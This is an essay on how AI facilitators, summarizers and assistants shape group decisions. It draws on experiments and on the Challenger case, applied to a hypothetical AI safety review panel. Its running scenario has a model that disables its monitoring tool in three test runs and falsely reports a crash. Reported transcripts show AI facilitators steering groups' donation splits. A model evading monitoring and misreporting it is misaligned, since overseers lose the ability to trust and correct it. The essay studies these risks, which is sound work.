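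But people also misunderstood each other in person. At a launch-site meeting the next morning, representatives of Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA they could not assure it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch pad. They believed they had made clear that they did not support a launch. NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation to stop, and the commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous.

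A single case can show that a particular kind of failure is possible, even among trained people with a formal review process, and trace how it happened, but it can't show how common such failures are or whether a video link would have changed the decision. The case is also a biased sample, because no commission would have taken testimony about managers overruling their engineers if the flight had landed safely. The witnesses had reputations to protect, and they disagreed about how much Hardy's remark mattered. Lund said it had made him wonder what he had missed, while Mason said it had made little difference to his own thinking.

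The case still gives a safety board reason to worry about objections it doesn't hear. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that before the launch he understood Thiokol and Marshall to be unanimous. A board that reads only a panel's final verdict could also think the panel was unanimous, even if the evaluator had objected and lost.

### The standing of an AI in the group

An AI has no rank until people give it one. In their review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note that labels such as "assistant", "adviser" and "manager" can give the same technology different positions in a group. They distinguish this perceived status from formal authority, which comes from an organization's procedures. If a rule required reviewers to explain in writing any departure from the AI's risk rating, the AI would have formal authority even if none of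 the reviewers thought much of it.

Yasseri and colleagues describe a "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. In an experiment they review, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the researchers told participants that their partner was a bot.

An AI with low standing can still influence a group. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, gave 20 teams of three or four people 40 minutes to solve a puzzle on a video call. An AI "Puzzle Master" played a recorded clue every five to seven minutes. Some teams received useful clues, and others misleading or pointless ones.

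Afterwards, 77% of the participants disagreed that the AI had been part of their team, and 93% disagreed that it had been a leader. Yet teams talked more about whatever it had just mentioned, even when its clues were unhelpful. They also picked up some of its vocabulary. One team had called the puzzle's jewels "diamonds" seven times before the AI called them "gems" in a misleading clue. The team then said "gems" the next eight times it mentioned them. When a later clue contradicted what the team had worked out, one member became suspicious, and another replied, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master."

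That reply points to a weakness in the design. Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that the title "Puzzle Master" may have implied authority. Also, no team received the same clues from a person, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an AI directs attention more or less than a human colleague would. The researchers think even a printed sheet of instructions would probably have had a similar effect.

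In their other experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to be either warm or formal. When an interviewer spoke with participants afterwards, their utterances contained an average of 3.00 words that had appeared in their own chatbot's replies, compared with the 2.79 expected from the shared task alone. The difference is small, but it means that participants carried some of the AI's wording into a conversation that didn't include it.

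For the safety panel, influence over attention may matter more than vocabulary. If an assistant keeps mentioning the cost of a delay, the reviewers may spend the meeting discussing cost, even though none of them would say they were taking orders from it.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how many members of a group were AI. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which random pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's description. Nobody knew whether a partner was human. The researchers later showed participants some of these exchanges and asked them to guess whether the partner was human or AI. In groups where up to half the members were AI, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it.

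When 12.5% of the members were AI, the AI agents tended to adapt to the people, although with three agents this could be chance. When at least a third were AI, the people moved towards the agents more than the agents moved towards them, despite their reluctance to copy an AI. At 75%, the group agreed strongly on a description, but the people in it agreed less with that description than people in groups with few AI members did. The reluctance to copy an AI also disappeared at 75%, though such a group contained only six people. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to conformity with the AI agents, which all began with similar wording and mostly kept to it, so that their wording became the group's norm.

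A panel with one AI among five reviewers is closest to the group in which the AI agents adapted. But if each reviewer pastes in text from a private assistant, AI may supply half or more of what the panel reads. The game is only suggestive evidence about verdicts, because its players were choosing words for a meaningless shape, with no ranks and nothing at stake.

People may also feel less pressure to go along with a single AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a cooperation experiment in which participants with a teammate labelled as AI were slightly less likely to say they matched their behaviour to what the group expected. Only one of several survey questions showed this difference, so it may be a chance result. Trust and fairness ratings were similar with and without the label, although participants saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate.

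The weight people give an AI's advice also seems to depend on their experience. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions with explanations from a language model. Lay participants relied too much on the AI, while experienced physicians better resisted its wrong advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested AI support for medical emergencies, a surgical resident said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says." Another resident thought overruling it would be hard but possible, and a senior surgeon had less confidence in the system than in other sources of advice. These are only a few people's remarks, but they suggest an AI could widen the gap between senior and junior reviewers if only the seniors feel free to reject it.

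The AI may also defer to rank. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured how often input from clinicians of different ranks persuaded three models.

| Model | Persuaded by medical students | By residents | By attending physicians | By specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

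Specialists persuaded GPT-4o about six times as often as medical students did, and Claude Sonnet 5 about four times as often. Some deference to specialists is reasonable because they usually know more, but on the safety panel the junior evaluator has the decisive knowledge. If the AI can see job titles, it might defer to the chair but not to the evaluator, which would add to the status effect the panel hoped to reduce.

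None of these experiments had a group weigh the same contribution from an AI, a junior colleague and a senior one. Lee and colleagues came closest. In their study, seniors dismissed a junior's objections that an AI had reworded and posted as its own, but no senior colleague posted the same objections for comparison. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by showing many panels the same sentence about the three runs, attributing it at random to an AI tool, a junior evaluator or a senior engineer, and counting how many panels ask to see the logs.

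## Why do groups miss what only one member knows, and can an AI facilitator help?

A group can overlook a decisive fact even when its members have equal rank. Members spend much of a discussion on what they all already know, and they tend to discount new facts that count against the option they favoured at the start. An AI facilitator can bring out more of what individual members know, but groups with the AI made better decisions in only one of two large experiments published in 2026.

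### How a hidden profile works

Researchers create a hidden profile by dividing up the facts so that the best option looks poor until members pool what they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) did this with a mock political caucus. Each member read descriptions of the candidates that left out some of the facts and were biased against the best candidate. The members of a group together knew enough to correct this bias, but groups chose the candidate who had the most support before the discussion. What members later recalled about the candidates showed that discussion had mostly preserved their distorted impressions.

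In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) used a version in which five people choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Ten facts describe each city, and each fact scores 1 if favourable, −1 if unfavourable and 0 if irrelevant. Each member, identified by a colour, sees only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts. The table shows how the cities score on all the facts and on each member's share.

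| City | All 30 facts | Blue's facts | Green's facts | Orange's facts | Pink's facts | Red's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldoron | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Myloria | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cragnio | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Eldoron is easily the best city, but every member's own facts favour Myloria. All five members know Eldoron's one drawback, its humidity. Five of its seven advantages, such as easy public transport, each appear on only one member's list. No more than two members know about any one of Myloria's drawbacks. If the members voted before the discussion, they would unanimously choose Myloria. Averaging their scores would also put Myloria first with 3, followed by Cragnio with 1.8 and Eldoron with 1.4.

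### Why shared facts crowd out private ones

Stasser and Titus proposed that a group's discussion is a biased sample of what its members know. People mostly bring up information that they all had beforehand or that supports what they already prefer.

Arithmetic partly explains the first bias. Suppose each of the five reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them mentions a fact known to *n* reviewers is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That is 83% for a fact in the safety case, which all five have read, but only 30% for the three troubling runs, which only the junior evaluator saw. The runs would probably not come up, even if the evaluator were no shyer than anyone else.

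Experts show the same pattern. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, had teams of three physicians diagnose two hypothetical patients. The physicians were more likely to mention facts that the whole team had, and mentioned those facts earlier. Members also tend to repeat shared facts, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for this repetition. If three reviewers each cite the same successful test, that one test may feel like three pieces of evidence.

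The second bias affects people even when they have all the facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that most people who began with misleading information still missed the best option after receiving the remaining facts, because they judged facts more favourably when those facts supported their first choice. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation that this bias alone would make almost half of all groups fail, even if their members shared everything they knew.

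People are less likely to solve a hidden profile when they know what the other members prefer. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 28% of people who knew the others' preferences solved it, compared with 61% of those who didn't. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they discussed the facts before stating preferences, and 7% if they stated preferences first.

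A group can therefore fail because a fact never comes up, or because nobody gives it enough weight when it does. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts. Nicholson and colleagues report that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the amount of unique information a group pooled, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on it. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that decision quality depended on how much unshared information a group discussed, not on how much shared information it discussed.

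These correlations suggest that getting more facts into the discussion should help. But it might not, because groups that share more facts on their own initiative may also weigh what they hear more carefully.

### Pooling facts through a computer

Typing might help groups share what only one member knows, because everyone can contribute at once and earlier messages stay on the screen. *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* (Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues, 2011) combined 94 studies, most of them laboratory experiments with students. Teams that relied on slow text tools such as email shared more unique information than teams that met in person, with a correlation of 0.43. Teams that used video, telephone or instant messaging did not clearly differ from those that met in person.

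The figure for email comes from only six studies, whose results varied widely. The panel's office chat counts as instant messaging, so even if the figure is right, the panel would get this benefit only by switching to a slower medium, such as email.

Sharing unique facts also seemed to help virtual teams less, with a correlation with performance of 0.33, compared with 0.43 in face-to-face teams. The pattern reversed for openness, meaning how much members told each other regardless of who already knew it, which had a correlation of 0.46 in virtual teams and 0.28 in face-to-face ones. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that general talk builds the trust that virtual teams otherwise lack. However, the figure for unique facts in virtual teams comes from just four studies.

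*Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making* (Dennis, 1996) gives the clearest example of groups that have the facts but don't use them. Groups that talked exchanged only a small part of what they knew and made poor decisions. Groups that used decision software exchanged about 50% more, which was enough for every one of them to identify the best option, but only one group did.

Dennis offers four possible reasons. Members may have been unable to fit the new facts into what they already knew, or the way they used the software may have interfered with their thinking. Anonymous comments that arrived late may have seemed less credible. Typed facts may have been less noticeable than spoken ones.

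The next year, *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making* (Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor, 1997) found that the result depended on whether members disagreed at the start. With a clear majority and minority, groups that used the software exchanged more information and made better decisions than groups that didn't, and took no longer. Without that split, they still exchanged more information, but they took longer and made worse decisions, mainly because members didn't process what they received. Visible disagreement may give people a reason to read what the other side typed.

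### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues tested whether an AI facilitator could do better. They recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups. Each group had five decision-makers and ten minutes to choose a city by text chat. Some groups had no help, some saw a single written reminder to share everything they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any information about the cities. Both had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

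Groups with the AI mentioned an average of 2.9 more facts than groups without help, a moderate to large effect (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the spread between groups, was 0.61). They mentioned about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Neither the human facilitators nor the written reminder made a reliable difference, though the human facilitators were participants with no special training.

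Much of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of groups without help. GPT-4o may have achieved this by calling on people, since 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, versus 25% of human facilitators' messages.

The extra facts did not improve the decisions. Of the groups with the AI, 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without help, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those that saw the reminder. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

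If the groups had added up the facts mentioned in their own discussions, 63% of those with the AI and 60% of those without help would have chosen Eldoron. At least half the AI groups that chose wrongly therefore had enough facts in the chat to choose correctly.

Groups seem to have given facts about Myloria too much weight. In a statistical model that Alsobay and colleagues fitted to the decisions, each extra point for Eldoron multiplied the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while each extra point for Myloria cut those odds by about half. If members had weighed both cities' facts equally, the two effects would have cancelled out. The researchers treat this as a description of the groups rather than proof of a cause, because the members determined which facts came up. The pattern fits the idea that people kept favouring the city they had first preferred.

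### More agreement, most of it correct

In November, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) obtained a better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose among three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ratings on ten attributes, such as teaching and citations. Everyone saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member saw two more that the others didn't. They told members that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and members could earn a bonus if all three voted for that person. Candidate A had four such ratings, and B and C had three each. Before the discussion, one member's facts favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C.

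A third of the groups had no AI, a third had a shared assistant that wrote to everyone, and in the rest each member had a private assistant. When someone posted a message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how much each of three responses would help: summarizing the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by arguing for a candidate the group was neglecting. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that response. The system discarded it if somebody had posted in the meantime.

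The AI received ratings only through what members wrote, so it could not identify the best candidate at the start. But it was given the names of the attributes, and the shared assistant was also told which member held each private attribute.

The share of groups that voted unanimously for the best candidate rose from 32.6% without AI to 56.5% with either kind of assistant. The table breaks this down, with the second and third rows calculated from the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes.

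| Final vote | No AI | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Total groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The largest change was in how often groups agreed, which rose from half of groups without AI to about four-fifths with it. Among the groups that agreed, the proportion that were right rose only slightly, from 65% without AI to 70% with private assistants and 68% with a shared one.

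The AI seems to have done more than push people to agree. In each AI condition, 11 more groups agreed on the best candidate than without AI, while only three or four more agreed on a wrong one. If the AI had nudged undecided groups towards a random candidate, wrong agreements should have risen about twice as much as right ones. A safety board would still want to know about the extra wrong agreements, because a unanimous mistake looks the same as a unanimous correct decision, while a split vote at least shows that members disagree.

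It is less clear how the assistants helped. Groups with the shared assistant mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private assistants mentioned 1.9, which was not a reliable increase. But after adjusting for how much they discussed, they repeated shared facts about half as often as groups without AI.

Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members had seen enough information by the end of the discussion to know that A was the best candidate. In 15 of the 26 successful groups with private assistants, at most one member had. That member may often have been the one who favoured A from the start and persuaded the others. Córdova and colleagues suggest that a private assistant might also get people to take unwelcome facts more seriously by repeating them, but they did not test this.

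Participants preferred the shared assistant on seven of eight survey questions, most clearly on whether they felt they were collaborating with it. One person with a private assistant disliked that it "had different responses for every group member." Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research that found private nudges more effective than public ones, so the equal accuracy here doesn't settle which kind of assistant is better in general. For an oversight team, a shared assistant is the safer choice when accuracy is equal, because private assistants carry a risk of correlated error.

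### Why the two experiments disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments' results. Simple 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the numbers of groups, put the AI's effect on correct decisions between a loss of 23 percentage points and a gain of 6 in the experiment with cities. In the hiring experiment, with both kinds of assistant combined, the interval is a gain of 7 to 41 points. But the experiments differed in many ways, and neither research team varied any of the features in this table.

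| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Favourites at the start | Everyone favours the same wrong city | Everyone favours a different candidate, and one is right |
| Rule for choosing | None | Most "exceptional" ratings |
| Pay | Flat | Bonus for a correct unanimous vote |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing of messages | Every 90 seconds | When the AI judges that one would help |
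| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
| What counts as success | Most members report the best city as the group's choice | All three vote for the best candidate |

The members' initial preferences seem the most plausible reason. When all five people prefer Myloria, nobody has a motive to argue for Eldoron, and everyone is inclined to discount new facts in its favour. In the hiring task, members had reason to disagree from the first message, and one of them already favoured the right candidate. Dennis and colleagues' 1997 experiment fits this explanation, because extra information helped only groups that had a majority and a minority. A direct test would give the same AI to groups that initially agree on a wrong option and to groups that are initially divided.

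The counting rule may matter nearly as much. It can't account for the gain by itself, because the groups without AI had the same rule and the same bonus, and only a third of them succeeded. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) also rated every attribute and paid people for the right choice, but their groups did worse than guessing. But the rule could have made the AI's help more useful, because GPT-5's summaries listed how many exceptional ratings members had mentioned for each candidate, and that count decides the answer under the rule. With GPT-4o's lists of pros and cons, the group still had to decide how much each item mattered.

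The difference in scoring probably exaggerates the contrast. About 90% of the groups that chose a city were unanimous about what they had decided, so the AI had little room to increase agreement. In the hiring task, a group with two correct votes out of three counted as a failure. Rescoring those groups by majority would show how much of the gain depends on requiring everyone to agree.

Timing may also have contributed. GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words and arrived throughout a ten-minute discussion, and some members said they felt rushed or interrupted. Adaptive timing seems better, but nobody has compared it with this schedule using the same messages.

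The evidence on devil's advocates is mixed. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. They warned that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. In another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, giving each member a candidate to argue for brought out more private facts but didn't improve decisions. In the hiring experiment, devil's advocate messages reached 76% of the people with a shared assistant and 56% of those with a private one, yet both conditions did equally well. Because the AI chose when to send the messages, this is only weak evidence that they weren't decisive.

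Group size and the choice of model are harder to assess. The five-person groups had two minutes of discussion per member, while a typical hiring group used about two and a half. GPT-5 may have been better than GPT-4o at judging what to write, but no one has run both models with the same instructions. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might summarize more accurately without making people more willing to change their minds. Alsobay and colleagues released their data and software, so other researchers could change one feature at a time.

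### Getting the three runs discussed

The review panel differs from the groups in both AI experiments. Four reviewers lean the same wrong way, as all five members did in the city task, but the evaluator already has a reason to disagree. The evaluator probably realizes that the runs matter, and may be keeping quiet because of the chair. Participants in the experiments had no bosses in their groups and little to lose by speaking.

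An AI facilitator seems most likely to help by getting the evaluator to mention the runs. If it asked for test results missing from the safety case, the evaluator could answer a question instead of challenging the chair. The facilitator should probably ask everyone, since one participant in the city experiment complained that a message addressed to them by name "singled me out." A private prompt would be gentler, but the evaluator would still have to raise the runs in front of the others. Either way, the facilitator could steer the panel by choosing what to ask about.

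The facilitator would also need to be told who holds which kind of information, as the researchers told the shared assistant in the hiring experiment. The panel could provide a list of who ran which tests. Such a list may be useful even without AI, since Nicholson and colleagues report that groups pooled more information and made better decisions when members knew who had which information.

After the evaluator describes the runs, the other reviewers may still dismiss them as a glitch because they already favour approval. The easiest precaution is to go through the evidence before anyone announces a verdict. Reviewers can still write down ratings first, as long as they keep them private. Even so, 60% of the groups that discussed the facts first still failed.

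Nicholson and colleagues describe two other methods that improved both information exchange and decisions. One is having the group rank all the options instead of picking a favourite. In the other, which they tested themselves, members imagine that their decision has gone badly wrong and explain why. The reviewers could imagine that the model had disabled a customer's monitoring a month after release, and discuss what they had overlooked. Making groups more accountable to an outside audience improved neither information exchange nor decisions, so a safety board shouldn't assume that its members will pool information better because a regulator will read the minutes.

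A standing board may have some advantage here. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify a suspect. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when members held different clues, groups in which at least two people already knew each other did best. People who know each other may find it easier to bring up something the others haven't heard.

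A larger difficulty is that safety decisions often have no answer that anyone can check. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave students a murder mystery in which different members held the critical clues. Among groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, 67% named the right suspect, compared with 35% of groups that believed the evidence was insufficient and that they could only make a judgement. The groups that thought they could solve the case also paid more attention to the critical clues.

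A panel that treats the whole release decision as a matter of judgement could make the same mistake as the second set of groups. It could instead treat the factual questions, such as whether the monitoring tool had really crashed, as problems to solve from the test logs before discussing how much risk is acceptable. Córdova and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their kind of facilitator helps when there is no decisive fact to find or no correct answer to reach.

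In both AI experiments, the researchers also defined the best option by counting facts, all weighted equally. Pieces of safety evidence differ in importance. If a facilitator kept a running list of pros and cons for the panel, the three runs might appear as one item against a dozen successful tests, although that item alone could justify holding the model back.

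## What does an AI summary do to a group's decision?

A facilitator that keeps a running list of pros and cons is writing a summary, and a summary can change a group's decision even if every sentence in it is true. Older decision software might hide names or count votes, but it let members read each other's comments as typed. An AI summarizer selects some of the comments, puts them in order and rewords them, so members who read only the summary can't tell what it left out.

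Experiments suggest that an AI summary can change people's opinions and choices, usually modestly. The participants were dividing donations or discussing politics, so any effect on safety decisions is an inference.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

Suppose the evaluator has reported the three runs in writing, and the other reviewers read only an AI summary of everyone's comments before voting. The table gives invented examples of four ways the summary could influence them.

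| Change | What the reviewers might read |
|---|---|
| Omission | "The monitoring tool stayed on in 98.5% of runs." |
| Order | Twelve successful tests, with the three runs in the last line |
| Restated number | "The risk rating proposed so far is 3 out of 9." |
| Suggested agreement | "The panel is converging on approval, with some follow-up." |

The first sentence is correct, since the tool stayed on in 197 of 200 runs. But it leaves out the model's false report of a crash, which is the more worrying part of the finding.

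The order of points in a summary could matter because readers may interpret later points in light of earlier ones, or stop reading before the end. The first point might have an advantage, as the first advocates did in Dubrovsky and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment didn't test summaries.

A number repeated in the summary can act as an anchor, pulling people's later estimates towards it. If only the chair has proposed a rating, repeating it gives the other four members a starting point they didn't choose.

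A summary that suggests agreement gives reviewers an impression of what their colleagues prefer, and people who know the others' preferences are less likely to solve a hidden profile. Language models may be prone to overstating agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that models show too much agreement when they act out human discussions, although it studied simulated groups, not summaries.

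### Dividing real money with an AI in the chat

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested AI facilitators on groups giving away real money. The 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice, worked in groups of three and helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members privately chose a percentage split, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately chose again. The researchers told them that closer agreement would give their group more influence over the donations.

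The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared three models that had only a brief instruction to help the group reach consensus. The second, with 225 groups, used Gemini 2.5 Flash in two roles and included a round without AI. As a summarizer, it recapped members' views and pointed out where they agreed or differed. As a questioner, it looked for problems such as hasty agreement or a silent member, and intervened with a question or prompt. Its instructions in both roles were to be neutral and not to introduce ideas of its own. The table shows average results from the second experiment.

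| | No AI | Summarizer | Questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during discussion (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to Global Fund for Women, compared with no AI | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages written by the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of participation (variance in members' messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

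Neither role significantly improved agreement, but there was little room for improvement. Without AI, the median agreement score after discussion was already the maximum, 100. Members all had the same information about the charities, and many held similar views from the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about groups that seriously disagree.

Members gave Global Fund for Women a smaller share when either version of the AI was present. A drop of 5.5 points is about a sixth of the 33.3% each charity would get in an equal split. The AI steered the groups' decisions, even though nobody had designed it to disfavour that charity.

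Parisi and colleagues call the steering analysis exploratory because they hadn't planned it in advance or chosen the sample size for it. It compared nine charities under two AI roles, and of those 18 comparisons, about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck. The result for Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons. But the analysis compared final splits rather than how much they changed during discussion, so the groups might have differed from the start. If it also treated the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the certainty of its results.

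The transcripts suggest how an AI could steer a group by repeating what members say. In one discussion, two charities helped animals and the third housed orphans. One member wanted a 40/40/20 split, and another had chosen 50/50/0 but was willing to change. Gemini restated the 50/50/0 split, later proposed it to the group, and then asked members to confirm it. About two minutes after the first member had suggested giving the orphans 20%, Gemini announced a unanimous decision to give them nothing. It had twice invited arguments for giving the orphans something, but nobody offered one.

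In another discussion, GPT-5 mini offered three sample splits and a member picked one. The AI recorded this as the member's proposal and averaged it with a second member's, so part of the supposed compromise came from the AI. It then asked everyone to accept the result before the third member had given any numbers. In a third discussion, a member who had wanted 70% for one charity asked whether the group was giving it 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that there was "some nice convergence" and that the member seemed to be moving towards the lower figure. The member then agreed, but might have done so anyway.

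The researchers chose these transcripts to illustrate different patterns, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs. Restating proposals may not fully explain the shifts, because the questioner seems to have shifted decisions on the women's charity more than the summarizer did. But the shifts tended to be larger for charities on which groups without AI varied most, as one would expect if numbers anchor people who have no firm view.

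### Feeling included

Participants generally preferred having an AI in the discussion. In explaining why, 90 of those who liked the summarizer best and 106 of those who liked the questioner best mentioned inclusivity. But members participated no more equally with the AI than without it, and they wrote slightly fewer messages. The AI also wrote a lot. In the first experiment, Gemini averaged 539 words per discussion, compared with 116 for the three people combined.

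Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. The evidence that participants felt included comes from their written explanations, because their ratings of being heard did not rise. In the paper's counts, inclusivity was the second most common reason people preferred the AI in both roles, although the paper describes it as the main reason. People more often praised the summarizer for adding structure (141) and the questioner for asking useful questions (134).

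A safety panel could easily miss this kind of steering. Its members might agree as closely as before and like the process more. The researchers could detect the shift only because about 75 groups in each condition had considered the same charity. A panel that decides a case once can't compare its decision with the one it would have made without the AI.

### The Habermas Machine

A larger study had already shown that reading an AI-written statement can change people's opinions when reading the original opinions does not. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants from the United Kingdom.

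Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted 16 candidate statements for the group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and kept the winning statement. Members ranked several statements produced this way and wrote criticisms of the one that came first. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, which members then ranked.

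In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In other experiments, about two-thirds of participants preferred the revised statement to the original. In a separate test, people ranked revised statements higher when the machine had received their criticisms than when it had not.

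Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about 8 points in groups that used the machine. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions instead, so the convergence came from more than learning what the others thought. It may not require AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

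The researchers checked whether the machine neglected minorities by using software to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Members' own views still moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26%.

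This measure shows which way a statement leans, but not which reasons it contains. A statement could give the evaluator's preference for holding the model back its exact share of weight and still not mention the three runs. The machine also selects statements it predicts members will rank highly, so one that includes an unwelcome finding may lose to one that leaves it out. The criticism stage would at least let the evaluator notice the omission and object.

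The machine may also have influenced people's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used it to discuss nine questions. On five of them, opinions across the groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and these shifts. But every group used the machine, so the researchers couldn't compare the shifts with those in an ordinary discussion.

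### Objections to agreement as a goal

Several critics object that the designers built the machine to produce agreement and then treated agreement as evidence that it worked. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* makes this point directly. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design overvalues agreement and limits people to writing and rating opinions in private. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe adds that Habermas did not argue for structuring deliberation around reaching consensus.

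*The Deliberative Deficit* points out that people may rank a statement highly because they have worked through their differences or because its wording is acceptable to everyone, and that rankings can't distinguish between the two. The paper proposes checking whether people's preferences line up with the considerations they accept. Under this approach, two reviewers could agree that a false crash report counts against release and that a fix would count in favour, but still vote differently. That result would be more useful to a safety panel than a vague statement everyone endorses.

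Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Cohen and Kugelberg suggested in a letter to *Science* that people's trust in the system might come from seeing it as objective and misunderstanding how its designers built it. If so, the same text might have less influence under a colleague's name.

The designers have answers to some of this. In 2024 they wrote that a statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the rule for combining rankings is explicit, so designers could change it to give minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system used a rule that depended only on the most dissatisfied member. A safety panel might prefer such a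 rule, but someone still has to choose it, and that choice affects what the panel reads.

The main result on agreement held up in the designers' own citizens' assembly, but no independent team seems to have published a replication.

### Opinions that large summaries lose

The Habermas Machine's groups were small enough for members to see whether a statement reflected their views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of up to 1,000 opinions, where omissions are harder to notice. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions about topics such as tariffs, vaccination and tipping. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, then rated an AI summary on how well it represented that opinion and on other qualities.

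The researchers used these judgements to train a scoring model, which then scored summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1. To study minority opinions, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries were less representative of people who said it did than of everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

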